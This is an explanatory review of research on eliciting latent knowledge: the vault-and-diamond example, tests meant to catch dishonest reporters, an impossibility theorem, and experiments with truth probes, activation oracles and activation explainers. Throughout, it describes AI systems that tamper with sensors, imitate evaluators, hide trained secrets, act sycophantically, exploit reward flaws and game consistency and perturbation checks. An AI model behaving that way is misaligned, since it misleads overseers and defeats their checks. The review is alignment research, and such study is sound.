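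A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the test checks whether answers are true, while the owner wants to know whether the reporter is honest. Friedl and colleagues describe a football referee who relies on linesmen, who are right 99% of the time. When they are wrong, his ruling can be honest but false. If a predictor's evidence were that reliable, an honest reporter would still give about three wrong answers in 300. The testers should therefore prefer cases with separate evidence that the predictor knows the answer, such as its correct forecast that the screen will tear and reveal an empty pedestal.

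### What 300 clean answers establish

Suppose the reporter gives no dishonest answers in 300 held-out cases. If it fails in a proportion p of such cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 0.01 this is about 0.049, and for any higher p it is smaller. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n cases with no failures give a bound of 3/n, so a bound of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases.

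The cases have to be independent. If the 300 cases are ten variations on each of 30 thefts, and the reporter always treats the variations alike, the developers have in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 9.5%.

More seriously, the bound covers only cases drawn in the same way as the 300. If people devised all the test cases, none includes a theft that depends on physics people don't know, so the reporter could fail on every such theft without affecting its test record.

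Even for plans of the kind the developers tested, a search can make a low failure rate dangerous. Suppose the reporter wrongly approves 1 plan in 1,000. It has a 74% chance of making no errors on 300 random plans. But if the vault's AI searches through 1,000 such plans, there is a 63% chance that the reporter would wrongly approve at least one. Since the search looks for plans that score highly, it may well choose that one.

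### Hiding evidence from the labellers

Developers can create hard cases by installing a second camera and showing the labellers only the first camera's footage. They train the reporter on cases in which the first camera is enough to tell what happened, then score it on cases in which only the second camera shows a theft. In these cases, a reporter that imitates the labellers will report that the diamond is safe.

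Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines a related idea, in which people see the extra sensors' readings before they label a case, but the predictor never has to forecast them. The reporter might work out what all the sensors would show and then report what a person would infer from them. This may not be much harder than imitating a person with one camera, because the AI could notice the extra sensors or guess where people tend to put them. When unsure whether a sensor exists, it could imagine the reading. Such a reporter would also pass the test with the second camera.

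A more ambitious version tries to cover every sensor that people might have installed. The developers install randomly chosen sensors and train a model to predict a sensor's reading from its description. They can then generate readings for many sensors that don't exist and show them all to a labeller. But every description in training referred to a real sensor, so if the model detects that a sensor isn't there, it may infer only that something odd has happened to the data. And if the vault's AI destroys or feeds false input to every sensor it finds, the correct prediction of what a sensor would have shown may be a faked reading.

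There might also be tampering that no sensor could detect. The Center imagines tiny machines that have taken apart everything in the room and replaced it with replicas. If someone breaks an egg, the machines make the sound of the shell cracking and quickly produce a yolk.

Another proposal is to have a second AI suggest an experiment, such as building an X-ray machine, that would reveal any earlier tampering. But the experiment could itself tamper with the sensors and produce alarming evidence in a safe vault. Counting steps might address this if revealing real tampering takes fewer steps than faking it. Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a hypothetical AI whose tampering takes 10N + 100 steps to carry out and N steps to undo, which exposes it. Tampering that takes 200 steps then takes only 10 to expose, but tampering that takes 2,100 steps takes 200. Someone starting from an untouched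 vault could tamper with it and expose the result in 111 steps (110 + 1), so the step count would make the vault with 2,100 steps of tampering look safer than the untouched one.

Developers can also randomly remove parts of the reporter's input, so that the input doesn't always show whether the labeller saw some revealing clue. This should make imitating the labeller harder. But the reporter can infer what the labeller probably saw, partly because a case enters the training set only if the labeller was confident about it. The Alignment Research Center points out that this inference might still be simpler and faster than translation.

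### Training on a series of evaluators

Developers can also test the earlier idea of training the reporter on increasingly careful evaluators, H(1) to H(N), in the hope that it will extrapolate to an even better evaluator. They train it on all the evaluators except H(N) and check whether it predicts H(N)'s judgements.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) tries this with descriptions in ordinary language. Each training prompt carries a label describing who will judge the answer. After training, the researchers use a label describing a judge the model has never encountered. They compare this method with ordinary training without labels, and with training on shuffled labels that no longer match the judgements.

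One of their two experiments concerned sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, one-digit addition problems with a proposed answer that was wrong about half the time. The model had to say whether the answer was correct. The label gave the evaluator's suggestibility as a percentage, which corresponded to a number s from 0 (for 0%) to 1.5 (for 100%). The reward depended on s:

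| Model's reply | Proposed answer is right | Proposed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger | s |
| "Incorrect" | 0 | 1 |

Training used labels from 33% to 100%, and the main test used 0%. The table gives averages over nine training runs for each method:

| Method | Wrongly agreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
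| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The average for correct labels combines six runs in which the model learned to follow the label with three in which it stayed sycophantic. Without any of this training, the model wrongly agreed 47.4% of the time.

The reward table shows that the model didn't have to extrapolate very far. When s is below 1 (labels below 67%), rejecting a wrong answer earns more reward than accepting it. The right reply therefore already earned more reward at about half of the training labels, and at 0% the model only had to keep doing what had earned more reward at 40%. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep based on its performance at a label of 17%, in the held-out range, which an owner couldn't do if their hard cases had no known answers.

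In the other experiment, on political bias, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on responses written from four points of view, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, each with a matching label. They tested it with the label "unbiased" on 1,350 pairs of prompts that took opposite sides of an issue. An automated grader judged 64.8% of the pairs even-handed, compared with 49.8% for ordinary training and 49.4% for shuffled labels. But the original model scored 82.0% before this training, though it refused more often, so the method preserved part of an ability that biased training had damaged. An unbiased judge is also arguably somewhere between the progressive and conservative judges in the training data, not beyond them. The researchers call these results directional, partly because the grader was closely related to the model that wrote the training responses.

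The Alignment Research Center's 2022 objection to tagged judgements also applies here: a model may learn only how evaluators behave. Such a model may treat a tag that no real evaluator could have produced as an accident. For example, if the tag describes the evaluator as never wrong, the model might treat this as an exaggeration and answer as an ordinary careful person would.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes two ways a model could use the label. It could use the label to look up which real evaluator is likely to be behind it, or it could believe what the label says about how someone will judge its answer. The researchers expect at least some of the second, because a label is useful wherever the model is otherwise unsure about the evaluator. They are uncertain, though, and think the problem deserves more attention.

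Their experiments can't distinguish a model that tells the truth from one that imitates an evaluator with no suggestibility who can do one-digit addition. That evaluator gives the right answer, so the two models behave identically. Telling them apart would require cases in which every real evaluator is wrong, a label for an evaluator who would be right, and an independent way to learn the answer.

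### Simulations in which the developers know everything

In a simulation, the developers can look up the truth. They could simulate the vault down to the position of every object, let a simulated thief fool every camera, and still label the case correctly. They can train the reporter on many such worlds and test it on new ones. None of the other tests could include thefts that no observer would ever detect, so within the simulation this test can catch even a reporter that imitates a very thorough investigator.

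But a reporter that is honest in simulations may not be honest elsewhere. If the predictor learns from simulations alone, it will probably be less capable than one that learns from the real world. If it learns from both, the reporter might have a perfect record in the simulations because it translates honestly there, yet imitate people in real cases. More realistic simulations would make it harder for the reporter to tell the two apart, but the Alignment Research Center considers it prohibitively difficult to build a wide range of simulations that are realistic enough. More advanced AI could help by learning to simulate the world, but the developers would then have to find out what the learned simulator knows about each case, which is the original problem.

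### Comparing answers to related questions

Testers can sometimes catch a wrong answer without knowing the right one. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr formalise this as a rule that if inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in some relation P, then the true answers y₁, y₂, … must stand in some relation Q. For example, a team can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster who gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the forecaster gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

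They applied such checks to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human and scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting a board with no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win, so it shouldn't change the score. Playing a forced move shouldn't change the score either, and neither should giving each side the other's position.

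| Check | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many when they searched deliberately for inconsistent positions instead of sampling at random. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

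These failures are errors of prediction, not signs that Leela is dishonest. Likewise, a reporter that gave inconsistent answers might be faithfully translating an inconsistent predictor. Passing a consistency check is even weaker evidence about honesty, because a reporter that always says the diamond is safe will never contradict itself about when it went missing.

Christiano and colleagues hoped that comparing cases could still expose a human simulator. Two plans might be almost identical, except that the tampering is obvious in one and invisible in the other. It would be suspicious if the reporter mentioned tampering only in the plan where people could see it. A simple human simulator would make this mistake because it handles each case separately. To avoid it, the reporter's answers must also look right when compared with its answers to other cases. If the testers choose those cases at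 random, the reporter may have to account for an enormous number of possibilities, and answering honestly might then take the least computation.

But a reporter could learn to play what they call the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers pass the checks that people can apply. They suspect that a winning dishonest strategy always exists, since otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. They don't know whether such a strategy would take little computation. The amount it needs depends mainly on the human model, so with a large enough predictor it might need less than translation does. They describe this argument as far from conclusive. Training many reporters and keeping those that agree doesn't help either, unless some of them are honest to begin with. If training favours human simulators, the reporters may just agree on what a person would say.

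#### Continuity

Sam Marks, an entrant in the 2022 contest, proposed looking for sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a thief makes ten attempts to steal the diamond behind a fake screen. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, and the time halves with each attempt, to about 4 milliseconds on the ninth and about 2 on the tenth. A camera that takes a picture every 3 milliseconds will always catch the ninth but can miss the tenth. If it misses the tenth, a human simulator reports a theft nine times and then says the diamond is safe. The direct translator gives almost the same answer about the ninth and tenth attempts, because almost the same thing happened.

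Testers look for pairs of cases in which the predictor's internal states are very similar, and check that the reporter's answers are similar too. This assumes that similar internal states represent similar situations. If a predictor stored its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change its internal state but would reverse the meaning. A direct translator would then have to change its answer abruptly and would fail the test, while a human simulator might pass. The situation itself can also change abruptly, as when a slightly harder push sends a ball over the edge of a table.

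A related proposal is to look at similar actions instead of similar internal states. If a plan covertly makes the camera show a diamond, a slightly altered plan might make it show an elephant, which anyone would recognise as tampering. This fails if any small alteration stops the whole plan from working. In an extreme example from the Alignment Research Center, an AI first installs a device that will cut the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code it has fixed in advance. If any of those actions is changed, the AI loses power and no tampering happens.

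#### Changing the predictor's state

Another contest entrant, Abram Demski, proposed an experiment on the predictor itself. It works like this:

1. Ask the reporter whether the diamond is in the vault. Suppose it says yes.
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's internal state that makes the reporter say no.
3. Rerun every later part of the predictor's computation that depends on what changed.
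4. Ask the reporter further questions, and have a person judge whether the answers fit together.

If the reporter is a direct translator, the change should remove the diamond from the predictor's model, and the rerun should forecast an empty pedestal from that point on. If the reporter is a simple human simulator, the smallest change might alter only a single frame of the forecast footage. Later frames don't depend on that frame, so the diamond would vanish and then reappear for no reason.

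A more elaborate reporter could pass by monitoring one part of the predictor's state, which the Alignment Research Center calls the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. If the signal has been altered, the reporter treats the change as a coded instruction such as "suppose the diamond is gone" and describes what a person would then expect. Altering the signal is a much smaller change than removing the diamond from the predictor's whole model, so the search in step 2 will choose it. The reporter's answers are then consistent with each other but have nothing to do with what the predictor believes. The experiment would be harder to pass dishonestly if each answer depended on a small, fixed part of the predictor, but predictors may not be built that way.

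### The impossibility theorem

The reporters that cheat on these tests all give correct answers wherever the developers can check, and answers that some evaluator would accept everywhere else. The June 2026 theorem by Friedl and colleagues shows that rewarding correct answers can't by itself rule out such a reporter.

They draw the situation as a causal influence diagram. For the vault, circles stand for facts about the world, such as whether the diamond is there (Y) and what the camera shows. A square stands for the reporter's answer (D), with arrows leading into it from everything the reporter can observe. Two other nodes stand for the evaluator's best guess about Y (E) and the reward (U). U depends on D and E. There is no arrow from Y to U because developers have no access to Y and can reward an answer only for matching the evaluator's guess.

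A change in conditions, such as a jammed gauge or a cleverer thief, replaces the probabilities at one or more nodes. An agent is a function that takes any such change and returns a policy, which is a rule for answering based on what the agent observes. An agent is *robustly capable* if its policy earns the highest possible expected reward under every change. The proof requires this only for the conditions used in training.

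An *honest* answer is the one that is most probable under the agent's own model. If the reporter's model gives a 60% chance that the diamond is safe, "safe" is the honest answer. This definition covers plain assertions, but an honest report of the 60% itself would need a different definition.

Now suppose the evaluator is always right in training but would be wrong under some condition outside it. The proof compares the goal of saying what is most probably true with the goal of matching the evaluator. In training, the same answers achieve both. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always tries to match the evaluator earns the maximum reward in training, so it is robustly capable under every condition the developers used. When the evaluator is wrong, the agent gives the evaluator's wrong answer, although its own model contains the right one. A training method that might return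 any agent with a perfect training record might therefore return this one.

The last step follows directly from an assumption that Friedl and colleagues call indifference. A method is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. Gradient descent is surely more likely to produce some agents than others, but this doesn't help developers who don't know which ones.

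The theorem also explains why the tests in this section can't give a guarantee. If the developers use the second camera to reject dishonest reporters, its footage becomes part of the evaluation and the test cases become part of training. The theorem then also applies to this better evaluator, as long as there are other cases the evaluator would get wrong. Better tests can leave fewer such cases, but they can't show from behaviour alone what the reporter will do in those that remain.

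Developers also cannot solve the problem by designing rewards that make honesty the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, people do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. This works because each bidder already has a goal, and the auctioneer hands over a real item. Friedl and colleagues point out that a reporter has to be honest even when nobody will reward it, so training has to shape its goal.

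The theorem leaves out ontology mismatch and covers only questions about the value of a single variable. A companion theorem, about evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training, also assumes that an answer affects only the reward. The vault violates this assumption because the search uses the reporter's answers to choose a plan. The proof of the impossibility theorem doesn't need the assumption.

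The theorem shows only that no method is guaranteed to produce an honest reporter. It is consistent with a method that produces an honest reporter in 99 runs out of 100, since the other run could produce an evaluation simulator. To estimate how likely each outcome is, researchers would have to train many reporters and see how they generalise, or find out which kind of reporter gradient descent tends to produce.

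Like the penalties described earlier, methods that read the network's internal state fall outside the theorem if they can distinguish between reporters with the same training record. For example, one reporter might use the predictor's representation of the diamond while another infers what the owner will think, and someone who could see this difference could choose between them. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback in training.

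Inspection can work only if the predictor itself distinguishes a good outcome from sensors that have been made to show one. Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers a predictor that forecasts sensor readings well but doesn't make this distinction. In some sense such a predictor doesn't know which it is forecasting, so it couldn't answer honestly. The Center calls this an extremely weird situation, and one could argue that there is no latent knowledge to elicit. But if every sophisticated predictor were like this, the owner's diamond would still be at risk, because a search could use the predictor to find plans that fool her.

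## What experiments on language models have found

Most experiments on how reporters generalise use language models. These models have learned many facts that people can check, yet they often output something else, perhaps because their developers trained them to, or because they are continuing a text whose author was mistaken. Researchers use this difference between what a model has learned and what it outputs as a substitute for the difference between what is in the vault and what its footage shows.

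A language model converts each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list layer by layer. The reporter in these experiments is often a *probe*, a small, simple classifier that takes the activations from one layer as its input. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, so training it means choosing a direction in the space of activations. If the sum is reliably higher for true statements than for false ones, researchers call that direction a truth direction.

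These experiments usually measure a probe's success by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

### Early probes and "quirky" models

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search, a way to find a truth direction without labels. It compares each statement with its negation and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two add up to about one, without both being one half. This seemed promising because a method that uses no human labels can't learn to copy labelling errors. But other properties besides truth satisfy the same condition. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues found that when a text includes a character's opinion, the probe may detect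 that opinion instead of the truth.

Two other projects from 2023 studied problems closer to the vault example. Fabien Roger and colleagues built benchmarks for measurement tampering, in which a model learns to predict several imperfect measurements of an outcome. They tested whether probes and fine-tuning could recover the outcome itself, using only training cases in which the measurements were right. Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation, testing whether fine-tuning can bring out what a capable model knows even when the labels contain errors.

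In the tampering benchmarks, nobody had taught the models the true outcome. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore taught models the right answers but also trained them to give wrong ones in some contexts. They fine-tuned eight models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition set, for example, a model given a "Bob" prompt should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

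They trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt, and tested them on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt. (For addition, a question is harder if the smaller of the two numbers is larger.) A probe trained on Bob's own answers had an AUROC of 0.53, which served as the floor. A probe trained on the right answers in Alice's contexts had 0.87, which served as the ceiling. The best probe trained on easy questions reached 0.79, so it recovered about three quarters of the gap:

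(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53) ≈ 0.76.

| Probe | Training questions | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on statement and negation | Alice, easy | 75% |
| Difference between average true and average false activations | Alice, easy | 69% |
| Contrast-consistent search | Alice, easy | 54% |
| Contrast-consistent search | All | 15% |

The last row is bad news for unsupervised methods, whose main attraction was that they could also learn from questions nobody can label.

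In Alice's contexts, "what is correct" and "what the model will output" coincide, so a probe trained on them could learn either. Probes on the middle layers mostly learned what is correct, while those on later layers sometimes learned what the model would output. This fits the reasoning behind penalising a reporter for reading the end of a computation. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe did almost as well on familiar questions as the best probe did. This rule needs no labels for the hard questions.

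However, Alice is always right in this experiment, on hard questions as well as easy ones, so a probe that tracked her opinion would have scored just as well as one that tracked the facts. The test shows that a probe can separate the truth from the model's output, but it doesn't show that a probe can separate the truth from Alice's opinion.

The same study tested a version of the warning that ARC hoped to get from heuristic arguments. A detector was trained on normal probe readings from Alice's easy questions, then used to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Its AUROC reached 0.95 without any examples of Bob. The detector seems to have picked up at least some of the difference in behaviour, rather than just the difference in name, because it did noticeably worse (0.69 to 0.90) on three sets of questions where Bob's behaviour differed little from Alice's.

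### How far truth probes transfer

The experiments on quirky models used the same kind of question in training and testing, but the owner of the vault needs a probe that still works when the kind of case changes.

Probes trained on plain statements can fail on negated ones. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this on six topics. The probes failed on all six with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The type of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, so improvement seems to depend more on the model than on the probe.

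*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that how well a probe generalizes also depends on the layer. Probes trained on simple factual statements were almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward. But between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always ranked false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. A probe that detects whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together would be expected to make this mistake. It would get "Paris is the capital of France" right and "Paris is not the capital of France" wrong. The problem disappeared in the middle layers, but a developer who checked only plain statements would have had no reason to prefer those layers.

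Researchers disagree about whether there is a single truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a probe on each of several datasets and found that the probes transferred poorly between tasks. Their directions were roughly at right angles, and the paper concludes that models represent truth differently in different tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found more mixed results in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes for five types of truth transferred well to one another. Probes trained on sycophantic answers did not transfer to these five types, and a probe trained on another form of lying did worse than chance (AUROC of about 0.28). But a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one.

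So a shared direction can exist even when a probe trained on one dataset fails to find it. As in the two-feature vault, several directions usually fit a single dataset. More varied data rules out some of them, but the owner can't label the kind of case that worries her most.

A sycophantic model, which tells users what they already believe, is behaving like a human simulator. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that probes transferred much better between sycophancy and the five types of truth in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in models trained further as chat assistants. The later training apparently moved the representation of sycophantic lies away from that of other falsehoods. If so, training a model to be a useful assistant can also make a truth probe less reliable.

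### Facts a model was trained to hide

In another group of experiments, researchers plant a secret in a model and test whether an auditor can recover it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The word appeared nowhere in the model's training data or prompt, so the model had to infer it. Both ordinary prompting and methods that inspect the model's activations recovered the word.

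A few months later, the group tried more kinds of secret in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025). Besides the word game, they trained one model to tailor its advice to a user's gender while denying that it knew the gender, and another to follow encoded instructions without revealing them. On tasks that required the secret, the trained models did about as well as models without this training that were given the secret in the prompt, which confirmed that the trained models used their secrets. A second, smaller language model then acted as auditor and guessed the secret from each technique's output.

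Methods that used the model's activations consistently helped the auditor, but the most effective techniques needed no access to them. These techniques had the model continue text that someone else had begun, sometimes in the user's role instead of its own. They may have worked because the training taught secrecy to the assistant character and not to the model as a whole. If so, the secrets were not very deeply hidden. The results also support only limited inferences about the vault, because prompting can reveal a fact only if the model would put it into words in some context, and a predictor that has learned only to forecast footage may have no such context.

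Training a model to keep secrets may also leave unusual traces in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* avoids it by using models that their developers had already trained to censor political topics. Its main tests used two Qwen3 models and 90 questions on 12 topics. As ground truth, the researchers used more than 1,500 facts that GPT-4.1 Mini had stated in at least three of 20 answers and that another model had verified.

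The researchers trained the reporters only on subjects unrelated to the censored topics, fitting linear probes to true and false statements and fine-tuning models on examples of honesty. The fine-tuning was among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers, though no technique eliminated falsehoods. Asking the censored model to classify its own answers as true or false worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model, and the probes had similar accuracy with less computation.

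These results show that honesty can carry over from trusted topics to untrusted ones when no secret was planted in the model. But the researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, because those answers proved that the models had the knowledge. The same answers also showed that the models could already express it, so success on these questions is weaker evidence about knowledge that a model has never expressed.

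### Reporters that answer in words

A probe answers one question. The reporter that ARC had in mind would answer any question in ordinary language, and an *activation oracle* is the nearest thing to it so far. It is a copy of a language model, fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input along with a question about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert each activation v at a placeholder token, where the oracle's own activation is h, by computing

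h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖.

The bars stand for length, so the formula rescales v to the length of h and then adds it. This lets one oracle read activations of very different sizes.

The training set has about a million examples. Some are questions about the instructions a model is following, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle has to reproduce the words just before or after the activations. All the answers are known, as they are in the vault's easy cases. The oracle is tested on models with further fine-tuning, whose activations were not in its training data.

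The oracle answered correctly 21% of the time on the secret-word game, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. The figures for the encoded instructions were 59% and 52%. In another test, models were fine-tuned on the tastes and origins of 100 invented people, and the oracle had to answer questions about a person when the prompt contained only the name. Its accuracy was about 14% across the open models, up from about 5% without oracle training, and 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. These low scores are not entirely due to the oracle. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly represented. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the oracle often guesses wrong and its answers give no sign of uncertainty.

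The main confound in such tests is *text inversion*. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would. This is the human simulator with text in place of footage. More than half of the training examples reward recovering nearby words, so the oracles should be good at it. The invented people were meant to rule out text inversion, since someone's favourite food can't be inferred from their name alone.

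Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, devised a stricter test. They gave Qwen3-32B pairs of problems, one complete and one missing necessary information, and found 54 bland phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning about both versions. The wording of these phrases doesn't show which version the model was working on, just as identical footage of the vault can have different facts behind it.

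The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of the cases where nothing was. The oracle therefore looks very much like a reporter that ignores the model's state. But these results count against it only if the activations on such bland phrases reflect the missing information.

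Jakkli and colleagues found a different confound when they applied an oracle to the censored Qwen models. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen, so it has learned the same suppressed facts. It revealed censored information more readily without activations than with them. The oracle's training had apparently weakened its own censorship, and it was partly reporting its own knowledge. Any study of a reporter built from a copy of the predictor needs to test the reporter without activations too, because otherwise a correct answer doesn't show whether the information came from the activations or from the reporter itself.

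The oracles did have some successes. When the researchers slightly altered a model's activations to push it towards talking like a pirate, an oracle detected the change before a reader could see any difference in the text. So the oracle can detect information that isn't in the text, though a change imposed from outside may be easier to detect than the ordinary difference between two beliefs.

#### Better oracles

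Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems in training. Their most useful change was to have a language model split another model's reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part, but might be answerable from the model's activations on that part. This rewards reading the model's state instead of the text, just as test cases with a known hidden theft would reward a direct translator. With this and smaller changes, the score on their own benchmark, where 0 is chance, rose from 0.244 to 0.435.

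They also argue that the earlier results looked worse than they should. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "no" to everything, which gives an accuracy of 50% when half the right answers are "yes". But they may still give "yes" a higher probability when it is right. Suppose an oracle gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 whenever a model is being sycophantic and 0.1 otherwise. It always answers "no", yet its probabilities separate the cases perfectly. On one sycophancy task, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.83.

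This is a good reason not to rely on accuracy, but it doesn't explain all the failures. Jakkli and colleagues' sycophancy test already used the threshold-free measure, and the oracle scored only 0.60, compared with 0.77 for a simple probe (which had the advantage of being scored on its own training data). Their test used a larger model, different prompts and only 20 examples, so the two results needn't conflict. The objection applies more to the identical answers in the missing-information test, because a small shift in probability might not have changed the answer.

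Bauer and colleagues reduced wrong guesses by asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight replies agreed. On the secret-word game, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% of those given, but only 19.4% of cases got an answer. The method therefore kept correct answers in about 18% of all cases and discarded them in about another 28%. Requiring agreement removes errors that vary between replies, but it wouldn't remove those of a human simulator, which would give the same wrong answer every time.

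Even the improved oracles often hallucinate, and extra training on narrow tasks never made them outperform simple linear probes on those tasks. In many settings, one can learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning. Bauer and colleagues expect oracles to be most useful for models that do more of their reasoning internally, but mistakes would also be hardest to catch with those models.

### Descriptions that a second network can use

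The most popular of ARC's winning designs rewarded a reporter for answers that help a second AI guess the predictor's internal values. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, have in effect built a version of it at Anthropic, at the scale of a commercial model. One network, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. Another, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to recover h. The two train together to minimise the average of

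‖h − ĥ(z)‖²,

where ĥ(z) is the reconstruction. No one has to label anything, so there are no human mistakes to copy. But nothing in this formula requires z to be true, or even readable.

The researchers therefore first trained the verbaliser to write ordinary summaries of text. After this stage, the reconstructions typically accounted for 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations, and further training raised this to 60% to 80%. In early runs without the summary training, reconstruction improved but the text degenerated into gibberish, which is consistent with ARC's objection about private codes.

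Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code in the readable explanations by paraphrasing them, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the explanations' ordinary meaning. The researchers still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

A milder form of ARC's problem did appear. The explanations made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly constant during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a famous chronicle that the text never mentioned. Deleting a false but related claim like this harmed reconstruction more, on average, than deleting an unrelated one, so a false detail can earn reward if it helps the reconstructor. Deleting true claims did the most harm, so the reward favours honesty overall, but the effect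 was too noisy to verify individual claims. The researchers advise reading the explanations for recurring themes.

#### When nobody knows the answer

The study also tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 represents a situation as a test without saying so, a question to which nobody knows the answer. The researchers checked 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned an evaluation. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10 evaluations, the model's written output never mentioned a test.

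The researchers couldn't check these readings directly, so they tested whether the readings changed as expected. Making the prompts more realistic tended to reduce the number of flagged transcripts, but the same would happen if the verbaliser only recovered the text and rated how artificial it looked. Changing the model's activations along a direction associated with being tested also shifted the readings as expected, which is stronger evidence because the prompt stayed the same.

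Another experiment resembles Abram Demski's proposal to change a predictor's state and see whether everything else changes accordingly. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but revealed in the prompt that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers took explanations in which even numbers were rewarded and changed "reward" to "penalty". They used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's state at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often, and random changes had less effect. This suggests that the explanations described something the model was using, because editing an account that only sounded plausible wouldn't have changed the model's choice. However, similar edits changed the planned rhyme of a poem only about half the time.

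Finally, the researchers gave automated auditors a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. The model learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented academic study. Auditors with access to the explanations could identify the root cause without seeing any of the model's training data. An older technique for finding features in activations didn't reliably help.

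The verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, though, so it had also learned from those documents. This is the same confound as with the censored models. A verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not the general idea of flaws in the scoring, which is some evidence that the activations mattered. If the knowledge had come only from what the verbaliser itself had learned from the documents, the choice of layer should have made less difference. But an auditor who had looked only at the later layer would have missed the root cause.

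### The words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, read activations without training a reporter at all. They ask which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, uses derivatives. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and h(final, t′) for the final-layer activation at the same or a later token. The lens for layer ℓ is the average

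J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)],

taken over tokens and a thousand prompts. It estimates how a small change at that layer would affect the end of the computation. Multiplying an activation by J(ℓ), and then applying the model's usual step for turning final activations into words, gives a ranked list of words.

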